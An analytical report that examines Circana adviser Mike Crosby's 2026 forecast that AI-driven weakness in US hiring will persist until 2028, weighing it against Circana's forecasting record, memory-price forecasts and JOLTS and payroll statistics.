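# Circana's forecast that AI's disruption of hiring will last until 2028

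## What Mike Crosby forecast in August 2026

On 9 August 2026, Mike Crosby, an adviser at the market-research firm Circana, told technology-services executives that AI would probably keep disrupting hiring through the end of 2027. He said job growth could return by 2028, once businesses had adjusted to working with AI. He also expected AI adoption to keep driving sales of security products, especially software that controls who can log in to what. Crosby was speaking at XChange August 2026, a trade conference at National Harbor, Maryland. Alspach (2026) reported the talk the next morning in *AI’s Workforce Shock Is Unlikely To Ease In Near Term*, published by CRN, a trade magazine for companies that sell technology to other companies.

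The forecast connects the labour market with the market for business technology, two subjects that people usually study separately. Crosby knows the technology market far better than the labour market, and he gave numbers only for the technology market.

### The firm, the adviser and the audience

Circana tracks sales, and much of its work concerns groceries and other consumer goods. It took its present name in 2023, after the research companies IRI and NPD merged. Its Reseller Tracking Service covers business technology, using sales records from many of the largest technology resellers in the United States (Circana, 2026).

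Many makers of computers, software and cloud services sell to businesses through such resellers, which often install and maintain the products too. Together, the resellers are called the reseller channel, or "the channel". Crosby's listeners ran managed service providers (MSPs), which are channel firms that run other companies' IT and security for a fee. One MSP in NYU's directory of alumni businesses looks after about 60 clients with some 5,000 devices in total. Its clients are growing companies that want professional IT without building their own department.

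The AI in the talk is mostly large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that can write, answer questions and produce code. An AI agent can also carry out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts and data on someone's behalf. *9 MSP Execs On AI Usage Concerns In 2026* (Alspach, Fairfield and Kovar, 2026) includes an example from the same conference. Amie Seisay, who founded the MSP Seisay IT Solutions, has a government client that is building agents with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The client's staff struggle to connect each agent to the right SharePoint site (a shared store of documents) and keep it up to date, so they ask Seisay's team for help. Such an agent needs permission to read some files but not others, so AI adoption can lead to security sales.

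Crosby comes from the hardware trade. His Circana staff profile, *Mike Crosby*, lists more than three decades of experience and executive posts at companies including Logitech, Fujitsu and Belkin. It lists no post in labour economics. Someone who regularly talks to manufacturers and resellers may well notice a hiring freeze early, but that gives him no particular insight into how long it will last.

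Crosby has a professional reason to watch hiring. In an interview the previous autumn, CRN's *Consultative AI Sales Will Drive Channel Growth Throughout 2026* (2025), he pointed out that companies buy much of their software by the seat, with one licence per employee, so a company that hires fewer people needs fewer licences. He called this effect "very, very early" and said Circana was watching it closely. Weak hiring at client companies is therefore a commercial problem for this audience as well as a social one.

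### Weak hiring through 2027, growth by 2028

Crosby described the current environment as "low-fire, low-hire." Employers dismiss and recruit few people, so most workers keep their jobs, but people looking for a first job or a new one find few openings. He expected AI to remain a major factor in hiring through the end of 2027.

Crosby forecast that by 2028 the industry would be "through a lot of this AI turnover and some of the staffing reductions" and would "start to show an inflection point on expansion and growth". He thought AI would be giving businesses "a little bit better tailwind" by then.

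The quotations about 2028 are Crosby's own words, but they are loose. Alspach paraphrases him as saying that job growth "could return" by 2028 and that disruption will probably last through 2027. The claim that the upheaval is "unlikely to ease until 2028" comes from the article's opening summary. This is a different forecast, because it mostly rules out a recovery before 2028, whereas "could return by 2028" means only that one is possible by then. Together, they suggest that hiring probably won't recover before 2028 and has some unstated chance of recovering from then on.

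It is also unclear whose jobs Crosby meant. Alspach writes that "the industry" is in a low-fire, low-hire state and will come out of it, which could mean technology companies, the reseller channel or American employers in general. The broad reading seems better, since "low-fire, low-hire" is a common description of the whole American labour market and Alspach writes of "the workforce" without limiting it to one trade. Still, if hiring revived only at technology firms, a defender of the forecast could claim success on the narrow reading.

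Alspach's article gives little explanation of the mechanism beyond "businesses have adjusted", but Crosby gave more detail in the 2025 interview. He argued that tariffs had raised companies' costs and that many companies felt unable to pass the whole increase on to customers, so they looked for savings in headcount, one of their largest expenses. Middle and senior staff carried most of the workload, so companies could most easily do without the entry-level employees they had not yet hired. AI could take over some of the work those recruits would have done. A company would notice no problem at first, but "in five years" it would have a gap in its next tier of experienced staff.

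This is a plausible account of how hiring can fall without a wave of dismissals, and it fits a low-hire, low-fire market well. But it raises two problems for the 2028 forecast. First, tariffs are half of the explanation. If hiring recovers on schedule because companies have absorbed their tariff costs, the recovery will have little to do with adjusting to AI. Second, the account puts the shortage of mid-career staff five years after 2025, in 2030. Total hiring might still recover in 2028, before the shortage appears (the shortage might even cause some of the hiring), but a company that finds itself short of mid-career staff in 2030 was hardly "through" the disruption in 2028.

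### Theron McLarty's doubt about the date

Alspach also spoke to Theron McLarty, founder and chief executive of Skout Advisory in Atlanta. McLarty agreed that AI was raising demand for security, but he was unconvinced by the forecast for jobs. "I’m not sure that mid-2028 is going to be the return" to normal for the labour pool, he said. He said the changes were arriving very fast and recalled that workers had taken a while to retrain in earlier shifts.

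Crosby expects the recovery to begin when businesses have finished reorganising and want to expand, whereas McLarty expects it to begin when workers have acquired the skills those businesses now want, which can take longer. If McLarty is right, there could be plenty of vacancies in 2028 while many of the people who missed out in 2025 or 2026 still lack suitable work. His objection identifies a delay that the forecast leaves out, but it has as little evidence behind it as the forecast, because he did not name an earlier shift or say how long the lag would last.

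"Mid-2028" is McLarty's phrase, and Alspach quotes nothing that exact from Crosby. Crosby may have given a month or a quarter in the session and the article left it out, or McLarty may have been rounding. "By 2028" could mean early January or any time before the end of that year, so it would be unfair to hold Crosby to the middle of the year because of McLarty's wording.

### Security and hardware

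Crosby was more definite about security. He said companies increasingly treat it as essential spending, and that they keep investing partly so that staff can use AI safely. Identity and access management (IAM) software checks who or what is asking for access and decides what they may do. It was among the fastest-growing kinds of software, up 21 percent in what Alspach calls the latest Circana survey. Alspach does not say what period the figure covers, and may be using "survey" loosely to mean Circana's sales records, which would be better evidence than a questionnaire.

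McLarty supported this point, saying that his clients worry about data leakage, which happens when an employee pastes confidential material into an outside AI tool. He added in his interview with Alspach and colleagues that some customers now see Copilot as the safe choice, so he has to explain that it carries risks too.

Lonnie Sublett, a conference attendee who owns the MSP LDS Networking, told the same reporters that customers are "not asking enough about security. They just want access to it." *For MSPs, ‘AI Is The Biggest And Greatest Conversation Starter’* (Fairfield, 2026), a CRN article, covers a panel discussion with Mark Williams, who was also at the conference and is a consultant at The Channel Company, which organises XChange. Williams described a "halo effect" in which a customer asks for a talk about AI and ends up buying something else, such as a data project or a security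 product. He said few MSPs were making money from AI itself yet.

AI may well be raising security sales, but partly because MSPs use conversations about AI to sell security to customers who had not thought of it. If the novelty of AI wears off, those sales might fade sooner than sales to customers who ask for protection unprompted. Later CRN research gives some support to Crosby's more modest point that security holds a protected place in the budget. Sumner (2026), in *Two Countries, One Opportunity*, counts cybersecurity among the areas that take the largest shares of IT budgets in Britain and the United States, well ahead of AI.

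Crosby also said Circana expects American businesses to buy less hardware in 2026 and again in 2027, with unit sales down about 5 percent and then 3 percent, before an "inflection point" in 2028. Higher prices should keep revenue steadier than unit sales. He said demand for AI infrastructure will keep memory and storage expensive through 2028. Supply should start to improve in 2029, and prices should fall later.

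Crosby's forecasts for jobs and hardware put the turning point in the same year and share a phrase. Alspach doesn't report Crosby connecting the two, though a link is possible because new employees need laptops. The jobs forecast is much less detailed. It gives only a date, while the hardware forecast also gives a quantity and how much it will change each year.

### What lies behind the forecast, and who gains from it

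Alspach's article gives no employment figures, model or probability from Crosby, and it does not define "ease". Crosby may have shown charts that the short news story left out. Circana's *U.S. B2B Technology Revenue Grows 10% in First Half of 2026* (2026), published four days before the talk, contains a forecast that combines sales data, advisers' judgement, "macroeconomic inputs" and statistical modelling, but it covers only sales and goes no further than 2027. Crosby's forecast of job growth in 2028 is therefore best read as the opinion of a well-connected industry adviser.

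The Channel Company, the vendors and Circana all had something to sell. The Channel Company runs XChange and owns CRN, as Alspach discloses. On its website, *Harness the Power of Our Audiences* offers technology vendors a way to reach resellers and MSPs through its magazines and events. The MSP executives at XChange are part of that audience, and they attend free, with flights, hotel and meals covered for accepted applicants, according to GovEvents' *XChange August 2026*. *13 Cool New MSP Tools For AI, Security And IT Operations* (Kovar, Fairfield and Alspach, 2026) describes vendors at the conference showing identity protection, tools for guarding administrators' accounts and software for policing employees' use of AI. Circana sells market data to manufacturers and resellers, according to its *B2B Technology*. At the same event, Circana and The Channel Company gave awards to the vendors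 with the best sales figures, including Dell, HP and Cisco.

Vendors, MSPs and organisers all hoped to hear that security will keep growing, so that claim needs checking against figures from outside the trade. None of them profits in any obvious way from two more years of weak hiring, and sellers of per-employee licences stand to lose by it, which makes the gloomy part of the jobs forecast a little more credible. The prediction of relief in 2028 gains less credibility from this, because it is comforting to people planning their businesses.

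### Five claims that can be checked

Crosby didn't specify how to measure his claims about jobs. The measures below are a reasonable reading of his words, with generous dates where he was vague. The hires rate is the number of people hired in a month as a percentage of all employees, and the layoff rate is the same percentage for people laid off or discharged.

| Claim | Measure | Date | What would count against it |
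|---|---|---|---|
| Employers keep hiring few people and dismissing few | US hires rate and layoff rate | Every month to December 2027 | A lasting rise in either rate before 2028 |
| AI is a major reason for the weak hiring | Hiring in occupations where AI could do much of the work, compared with similar occupations where it could not | To December 2027 | Both groups rise and fall together |
| Job growth returns | Monthly change in US payroll employment, together with the hires rate | By December 2028 | No sustained improvement over 2027 |
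| AI adoption keeps security sales growing | Sales of identity and other security products, compared with all business software | To December 2027 | Security grows no faster than other software |
| Hardware sales recover | Units sold through US resellers | Full year 2028, compared with 2027 | A further fall in units |

The claim that AI is the cause is the hardest to settle, and the rest of the jobs forecast depends on it. High interest rates, tariffs or a slowing economy could each keep hiring low until 2028 and then ease, allowing it to recover. The hires rate would then follow the path Crosby described, even though his explanation was wrong. The comparison between occupations is meant to detect this, because a general slowdown should affect comparable jobs about equally, whether or not AI can do them.

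## Circana's sales data and how its earlier forecasts turned out

Circana has good evidence about what American businesses buy from resellers, but no direct evidence about whom those businesses employ. Since 2024, its sales forecasts have also often been wrong about when sales would grow. Both limitations affect how much confidence Crosby's date of 2028 deserves.

### What Circana counts

Circana collects point-of-sale data, the records resellers make of each sale. For each product category, it tracks units sold, revenue and average selling price (revenue divided by units sold). According to Circana's *Annual Growth of 3% Forecast for B2B Technology Market* (2025), the hardware data cover 23 product groups, from notebooks and servers to input devices such as keyboards.

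These records include only purchases made through resellers. They exclude what companies pay Amazon directly for computing power or OpenAI directly for its models. Cloud services made up only $1.69 billion, or about 5 percent, of the $35.3 billion that Circana recorded in the first half of 2026. That $1.69 billion is a small fraction of what American companies spend on the cloud. Much of what businesses spend on AI itself is therefore missing from Circana's data.

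Circana's sales data doesn't measure employment, though sales can give hints about it. In CRN's *Component Shortages Could Impact PC Refresh*, an interview from early 2026, Crosby said that most of the PCs companies bought to renew their fleets in 2025 replaced old machines rather than going to new employees, so buyers had added fewer monitors and docking stations. This is a sensible inference, since a new employee needs a monitor and dock, while a replacement laptop can use the existing ones. But Crosby gave no figures for it, and he also said that monitors and docks last five to seven years, against about four for a PC. A surge in monitor sales in 2027 or 2028 could therefore come from overdue replacements instead of hiring.

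Circana produces a forecast called *Future of B2B Technology* twice a year. According to Circana's *Improving Economic Conditions and Anticipated PC Refresh to Drive B2B Technology Growth* (2024), the statistical part of the forecast uses time-series analysis, which extends patterns in past sales. The press releases give headline results without equations or margins of error, so an outsider can't tell how much an adviser such as Crosby has manually adjusted a number.

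In the January interview with CRN, Crosby named unemployment and inflation as this model's two big inputs. He spoke of unemployment peaking at about 4.7 percent, perhaps rising a little further in 2027, and improving in 2028. He later said, "We don’t really get back to job expansion until probably 2028." He therefore gave the 2028 date at least seven months before the XChange talk, and it appears more closely connected to the modelling than the talk alone would suggest.

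A model that takes unemployment as given to predict laptop sales provides no evidence about unemployment, so it lends little support to Circana's hiring forecast. Crosby did not say whether Circana made its own unemployment projection or took one from another forecaster, but the projection is unlikely to have come from resellers' sales data.

Crosby's explanation also shifted. In January he attributed the 2028 upturn mainly to more settled tariffs, lower interest rates and tax changes that favour investment. He agreed with his interviewer that AI had been "an easy answer" for companies explaining layoffs that had other causes too. By August, in Alspach's account, job growth would have to wait until businesses adjusted to AI. This was a change of emphasis, since Crosby had also said in January that AI was taking over work that new recruits would have done. But the main reason changed while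 the year stayed the same, so it is hard to treat the date as a result of his reasoning about AI.

### Why revenue rose while companies bought less hardware

Circana recorded $35.3 billion in sales in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. Hardware brought in $17.67 billion (up 11 percent), software and services $15.98 billion (up 8 percent) and cloud $1.69 billion (up 15 percent). For the second half, Circana forecast $35.7 billion, up 6 percent, with slower growth in both hardware and software. It forecast a further 5 percent rise for 2027, even though it expected the economy to cool.

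These look like the accounts of a business world that is expanding, but a good deal of the growth is price. Crosby's figures for hardware in the whole of 2026, published on Circana's page for business technology, have unit sales falling 4.8 percent and the average selling price rising 13.9 percent. Revenue is the number of units multiplied by the average price, so the two changes combine like this:

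0.952 × 1.139 = 1.084

That is an increase of 8.4 percent, which differs from Crosby's revenue growth figure of 8.5 percent only because of rounding. American businesses were on course to pay their resellers over 8 percent more for about 5 percent fewer items.

An average selling price can rise even if no product's price does, because buyers may choose better machines. Crosby attributed part of the increase to this, especially to PCs equipped for AI or with extra security features, and most of it to the cost of components, above all DRAM (a computer's working memory) and NAND (the flash memory used for storage). Unit sales are also a crude measure, because a count that includes both servers and keyboards can fall when companies buy fewer keyboards.

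Even so, rising hardware prices had a large effect on total revenue growth. Hardware supplied roughly $1.75 billion of the $3.15 billion increase in the first half. If hardware unit sales fell 4.8 percent in that half, as Crosby expected for the year, then at 2025 average hardware prices total revenue would have grown about 2 percent instead of 10 percent. This estimate is rough because it counts better specifications as price increases and ignores higher software prices, but 2 percent is probably closer than 10 percent to the growth in what businesses actually bought.

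IDC, a market-research firm that counts PC shipments worldwide, also reported in July that shipments were falling while revenue climbed, because manufacturers were raising prices faster than demand dropped (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). In June, Ubrani (2026) had forecast that the average PC would cost 17 percent more in 2026.

Some of the first half's spending may also have come early. Global PC shipments fell 20.1 percent in the third quarter, and IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes this partly to manufacturers and resellers who had stocked up before prices rose. Circana's figures record sales to customers, so stockpiling by resellers would not inflate them, but a business buying its autumn laptops in May would.

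Software and services revenue grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, even though Crosby had worried the previous autumn that companies hiring fewer people would need fewer licences. Either the effect is still small or higher prices and other purchases have hidden it. A reseller can have a good year while its clients hire almost nobody, so Circana's forecast of growth in 2027 is compatible with Crosby's pessimism about jobs that year.

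### Forecasts and outcomes since January 2024

In January 2024, Circana predicted in *Three Years of Escalating Sales Growth Forecast in US B2B Technology* that sales would grow 7 percent that year, exceed $70 billion in 2025 and reach close to $80 billion in 2026. By August, it was forecasting $66 billion for 2024, $71.4 billion for 2025 and $77 billion for 2026. Crosby gave the corresponding growth rates of 5, 8 and 8 percent in an interview that summer, CRN's *Momentum Growing In B2B Spending*.

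Sales were flat in 2024, at $63 billion. Crosby (2025) reported that result in *B2B Technology Market Forecast to Grow 6% in 2025*, and Circana halved the 6 percent forecast to 3 percent in August. Sales grew 4 percent in 2025, to $65.8 billion, according to Circana's March release, *B2B Technology Market Forecast to Grow 3% in 2026* (2026). Five months later, Circana's first-half result and second-half forecast added up to $71 billion for 2026, which would be growth of about 8 percent.

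| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2024 | 7% growth (about $67bn) | $63bn | About 7% too high |
| August 2024 | 2024 | $66bn | $63bn | About 5% too high |
| January 2024 | 2025 | Above $70bn | $65.8bn | At least 6% too high |
| August 2024 | 2025 | $71.4bn | $65.8bn | 8.5% too high |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 6% growth (about $66.8bn) | $65.8bn | 1.5% too high |
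| August 2025 | 2025 | 3% growth (nearly $66bn) | $65.8bn | Under 1% |
| January 2024 | 2026 | Near $80bn | About $71bn, half of it still a forecast | About 13% too high |
| August 2024 | 2026 | $77bn | As above | 8.5% too high |
| Autumn 2025 | 2026 | 4–5% growth (about $68–69bn) | As above | 3–4% too low |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 3% growth (about $67.8bn) | As above | 4.5% too low |

A change in what Circana counts could produce errors like these without any mistake in forecasting, for example if it had dropped a product category or lost a large reseller from its data. The totals show little sign of such a change. The August 2024 forecast and the flat result for 2024 both imply sales of about $63 billion in 2023. The growth rates published in August 2026 imply $65.8 billion for 2025, the same figure Circana reported in March.

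In August 2025, Circana put hardware sales in the first half of that year at more than $16 billion, but the growth rate it published a year later implies slightly less. A revision of that size can't explain a $5.6 billion miss. The January 2024 release is harder to check because it has no total for 2023.

An error of 8.5 percent is large for a forecast of total sales, because total sales change slowly and the forecast is meant to predict that change. In August 2024 Circana expected sales to grow by more than 13 percent between 2023 and 2025, but they grew by about 4 percent. A forecast of no growth would have been off by 4 percent for 2025, about half of Circana's error.

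Circana's August 2024 forecast of $77 billion in revenue for 2026 is closer than an assumption of no growth, but partly by luck. Circana had expected companies to buy more PCs, but a jump in memory prices brought revenue nearer to the forecast. The forecast was 14 percent higher than the $67.8 billion that Circana still expected in March 2026.

The error for 2024 is the most striking because the year was already more than half over. Sales had been flat in the first half, so growth of 5 percent for the year required about 10 percent in the second half. Crosby told CRN he expected this because companies had bought huge numbers of PCs in 2020 and 2021, and those machines were reaching the end of a four-year life. He also noted that Microsoft was going to stop supporting Windows 10 in October 2025 and that interest rates were about to fall. These reasons were sound, and he did warn that the presidential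 election might make businesses pause.

Computer replacements came later than Circana had expected. In the autumn of 2025, Crosby told CRN that he had never seen companies move to a new version of Windows so slowly, and that only about half of the installed machines had switched. Small businesses were the slowest to switch. Overall growth came about a year later than Circana had expected and was weaker than it had forecast.

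This was a nearly ideal case for a forecaster, because Circana knew roughly how old the machines were and the deadline was public. Nobody has a comparable schedule for when businesses will finish reorganising around AI.

Crosby has also predicted something like a hiring recovery before. In Circana's January 2024 release, he said, "Many businesses will be returning to organizational expansion." He may have meant new offices or lines of business as well as new staff, so it would be unfair to call this a failed jobs forecast. But by August 2025 he listed "headcount reductions" among the market's unknowns, and a year later he described a market where employers hire few people.

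His talk in August 2026 took place about 17 months before the start of 2028 and 29 months before its end. Circana's sales forecasts made that far ahead had large errors, which shrank to almost nothing only when the target year was well under way. The percentage errors can't be applied to jobs, because total employment changes much less from year to year than technology spending does. The record is also thin, with overlapping forecasts for only three target years, and the errors were not all in the same direction. But turning points are hard to predict for jobs too. Circana was about a year off in predicting a recovery in its own market, even with detailed sales data, so its 2028 date for jobs should have a margin of at least a year on either side.

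### Hardware and memory in 2028

Circana's forecasts of hardware units have been steadier than its forecasts of revenue. In January 2026 Crosby told CRN that unit sales would fall by about 4 percent in 2026 and another 3 or 4 percent in 2027, then rise slightly in 2028. His August unit forecasts were nearly the same, but his forecast for 2026 hardware revenue had gone from 2 percent growth to 8.5 percent, so he had failed to anticipate the price of memory.

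IDC expects a much deeper fall than Circana does. In December it forecast that PC shipments would drop 13.9 percent in 2026 and 11.2 percent in 2027, to 227 million machines, before rising 4 percent in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). IDC's count for 2027 would be about 24 percent below its 2025 level, while Circana's would be about 8 percent below.

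A milder fall in Circana's figures than in IDC's is plausible because the two firms count different sales. IDC counts PCs shipped worldwide to households and companies, while Circana counts all kinds of hardware, but only what American organisations buy from resellers. IDC expects manufacturers to abandon much of the cheap end of the market, where many households shop, and Crosby thought in January that manufacturers would favour business customers when parts ran short.

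How much milder is hard to say, given how quickly IDC has had to revise its forecasts. Late in 2025, IDC expected PC shipments to fall 2.4 percent in 2026, but by March it expected an 11.3 percent fall, Tarre (2026) reported in *IDC cuts 2026 PC forecast as memory shortages bite*. In February, IDC (2026) still expected shipments to be flat in 2027, but it now expects a second double-digit fall. Circana's forecast of a 3 percent decline in 2027 dates from August and may well need to be revised to a steeper decline.

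Both firms expect the market to turn in 2028, but IDC forecasts growth of only 4 percent. That would bring shipments to about 236 million, a fifth fewer than in 2025. If Circana's "inflection point" is similarly small, Crosby's hardware forecast could come true while sales are still poor.

AI data centres have bought so much memory that makers of PCs and phones are short of it, and IDC estimates that AI customers have already secured about half of production capacity. Crosby expected no relief before 2029. But Morales (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that TrendForce, a research firm that follows the memory industry, expects memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028.

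Part of this difference again comes from scope. TrendForce's headline forecast is about the price of memory itself, while Crosby was talking about when a reseller's customers would see relief, and he pointed out that the prices they pay usually lag. But he didn't expect even availability to improve until 2029, so the two forecasts still differ by perhaps a year.

Other forecasters disagree about when the memory shortage will ease. Investment analysts at Bernstein, cited by Notebookcheck, expect DRAM prices to rise 43 percent in 2027 and then fall by just over half in 2028, which would still leave them at twice their level before the shortage. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, though in July it said "early 2028". In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a study for the advisory firm Gartner, Masters (2026) expects DRAM to stay in short supply through 2030.

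Crosby's date is within this range, but none of these forecasters has a record that inspires much confidence. In May, with the year already in progress, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market by 61 percent, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion. As recently as July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would keep rising in 2027 and that only NAND supply would loosen in the second half.

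A rise in hardware sales in 2028 would not necessarily support Crosby's view of jobs, because sales could rise for other reasons. PCs that companies bought in 2024 and 2025 will reach the usual replacement age of four years in 2028 and 2029, and the companies may replace them whether or not they are hiring. Crosby told CRN that this cycle could become less uniform, with firms that use a lot of AI replacing machines every three years and others waiting five or six. Cheaper memory would also bring back buyers who had put off a purchase.

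The hardware and jobs forecasts both name 2028, but that agreement is weak evidence for either. Crosby said in January that Circana's algorithm showed the whole economy accelerating in 2028, and that its inputs included unemployment. If the hardware forecast already assumes a better labour market in 2028, both forecasts depend on the same guess about the economy.

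## What job statistics and layoff announcements show

Official statistics support Crosby's description of the American labour market better than his explanation. In October 2026, employers were hiring few people and dismissing very few, as Crosby had described in August. But payrolls have grown faster in 2026 than in 2025, unemployment is low, and official statistics do not record why employers left jobs unfilled. Employers do give reasons when they announce layoffs, and they have named AI in about a fifth of the job cuts announced in 2026. However, announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs, and the reasons are self-reported.

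### How the government counts hires, layoffs and unemployment

The hires, layoff and quits rates come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which samples about 21,000 workplaces each month. Each rate is a percentage of all employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) defines a hire as any addition to the payroll during the month, including seasonal staff and people returning from a layoff of more than seven days. "Layoffs and discharges" covers everyone the employer removed, including workers fired for theft and shop assistants whose Christmas jobs ended. Quits are voluntary departures other than retirements and transfers.

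The survey defines an opening as an existing job that could start within 30 days and that the employer is actively trying to fill from outside the organization. It counts openings only on the last business day of the month, so a job that an employer advertises on the 5th and fills on the 20th counts as a hire but not as an opening.

The monthly jobs report draws on two other surveys. One asks employers how many people are on their payrolls, and the headline figure is the change in that number. The other asks households who is working and who is looking for work. Those two groups make up the labour force, and the unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force looking for work. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labour force, so the rate can fall without anybody finding a job. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate drops from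 5 percent to about 4 percent (4 in 99).

### Why low hiring hurts job-seekers most

A low-hire, low-fire market mainly hurts school-leavers, graduates, parents returning to work and anyone who has just lost a job. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas as saying that people laid off then were "finding it harder to quickly secure new roles".

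A low quit rate makes this worse. When an employee leaves for a better job, the old employer often needs a replacement, who may leave another job vacant, and one of the vacancies in this chain may go to a beginner. Fewer of these chains started in 2025. Some employers pulled back on hiring that year, and workers who doubted their prospects mostly stayed in their jobs, according to HR Brew's *After shutdown-driven delay, the latest JOLTS report revealed another mixed bag* (2025).

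The unemployment rate can stay the same even when finding a job becomes much harder. If 100 people start looking for work each month and each takes three months to find it, 300 are unemployed at any time. If only 60 start looking each month but each takes five months, 300 are still unemployed.

### The figures since August

When Crosby spoke on 9 August, the latest JOLTS figures were for June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had published them five days earlier. The table shows the June, July and October figures as first published. Those for July and October come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026).

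| | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 7.4 million | 7.3 million | 7.7 million |
| Hires | 5.3 million | 5.1 million | 5.4 million |
| Quits | 3.2 million | 3.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.8 million | 1.7 million | 1.6 million |

August was slightly weaker than October, with 5.27 million hires and 3.04 million quits, according to EconoTimes' *September JOLTS Data Show Quits Up 321,000 and Hires Up 131,000* (2026). The September rise reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *US job openings jump as layoffs fall in September* suggests that August had about 7.2 million openings.

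In October, the rates were 3.4 percent for hires, 1.0 percent for layoffs, 2.1 percent for quits and 4.6 percent for openings. *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* (Irwin, 2026) describes the layoff rate as near historic lows. The hires rate is also low, though less so. It was close to 4 percent in 2019, before the pandemic, and at that rate employers would have made roughly 800,000 more hires in October.

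"Low-fire, low-hire" was accurate in August and still is, but Fortune (2025) had already described the economy that way in December 2025, eight months before the XChange talk. Crosby deserves credit for expecting the pattern to last, though so far it has lasted only a few months beyond his talk.

The openings rate was the highest since May 2024. Openings rose by 214,000 nationally, but finance and insurance added 162,000 and professional and business services added 108,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell. Irwin points out that both are white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Employers would be unlikely to advertise for more of these workers if AI were steadily removing the need for them.

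A single month's figures may be unreliable, however. Openings in finance and insurance rose by 58 percent between September and October, to 443,000, which is hard to believe of an industry that hired only 92,000 people in July. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurers shed jobs in November for the 13th month in a row. Revisions can also be large. The first estimate for October 2025 was 7.67 million openings, and a month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut it by 221,000 and raised the estimate of hires by 219,000. A similar revision this year would erase the whole October increase.

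Employers can also advertise jobs without hiring. In October, national job openings rose while hires fell by 104,000 to 5.4 million, about the same as a year earlier.

Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected growth of about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in the month and 1 million over the year. Economists called the report confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). Sampling error alone can move the monthly payroll figure by more than 100,000 in either direction, so a loss of 6,000 is best read as roughly no growth.

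Job growth looks better over the whole year. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), an Associated Press story from before the November report, puts average growth at 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Including the November loss and the revisions lowers the 2026 average to about 70,000.

If "job growth" means growing payrolls, it returned about two years earlier than forecast. Crosby presumably meant something more like a normal hiring market, and on that reading his forecast is still on course, because the hires rate has barely moved. Payrolls can grow while the hires rate stays flat because payroll growth is the small difference between two large flows, hires and departures. One tenth of a percentage point on the hires rate is about 160,000 people, twice a typical month's job growth in 2026, so growth at that typical pace may not change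 the hires rate when it is rounded to one decimal place.

Crosby's unemployment figure has proved less accurate. The rate in November was 0.7 points below the peak of about 4.7 percent that he mentioned in January. The lower rate doesn't mean the job market is good, because many people left the labour force, but it means the economy has not followed the path on which he first based the 2028 date.

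### Explanations other than AI

Employers might be hiring few people because few are available. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, who took this view of the November report and called it "awesomely strong". In this view, the economy is close to full employment and cannot add many jobs because most people who want one have one. The October figures give this some support, since 4.1 percent unemployment in a labour force of around 170 million means about 7 million people were looking for work, fewer than the 7.7 million openings.

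Employers who compete for scarce workers normally have to raise pay, but hourly pay rose only 3 percent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 percent. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, noted that this was the slowest wage growth in more than five years and concluded that the country was stuck in "low hire, low fire". Weinberg may still be right, because wages can lag. But the labour force could also be shrinking partly because hiring is so weak that people have stopped looking for work, in which case the shortage of workers is as much a result of low hiring as a cause. The household survey counts people who want a job but have stopped searching. A rise in their number would support this explanation, since retirements or lower immigration would shrink the labour force without increasing that number.

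High interest rates are an older explanation for weak hiring. The Federal Reserve raised them in 2022 and 2023 to bring down inflation, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Job openings have fallen far from their peak of 12.1 million in March 2022, and Fortune's December 2025 report partly attributed the decline to the lingering effect of those rates. The Associated Press likewise blamed the 2025 job market stall on high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy, without mentioning AI.

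The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, faster than would be expected if high interest rates were still the main cause of weak hiring. But a boom in AI investment contributed to that growth, and data-centre construction could be hiding a slump among ordinary employers who have to borrow at today's rates. Splitting growth and hiring by industry would help test this, since high rates should hurt housebuilders and small firms most and barely affect companies with plenty of cash.

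Inflation affects hiring through both interest rates and companies' own costs. Andy Challenger listed rising costs among the causes of hiring freezes in November 2025, and Crosby similarly cited tariffs. A year later inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, and economists expected a rate increase even after the poor November jobs report. In January Crosby had counted on lower interest rates to help bring about the 2028 upturn, and rates could still fall by then.

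Andy Challenger also mentioned industries "correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic". A company that hired too many people in 2021 can go years without replacing people who leave. The effect of such corrections is especially hard to separate from that of AI, because technology companies hired heavily in the boom and adopted AI early. Timing is the best clue, since a correction should fade as staffing returns to normal, while an AI effect should grow as the tools improve and spread. By the end of 2026 the boom had been over for more than four years, so over-hiring is a weaker explanation for low hiring this year than it was in 2023.

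Strong output with little job growth also means that output per worker is rising. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, described the economy as settling into "a new normal where job growth is quite slow", with productivity contributing more to output. AI could be responsible, and the pattern roughly fits Crosby's account. But productivity also rises when companies buy better equipment, or when they leave posts empty and give the remaining staff more work.

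### A rough comparison by industry

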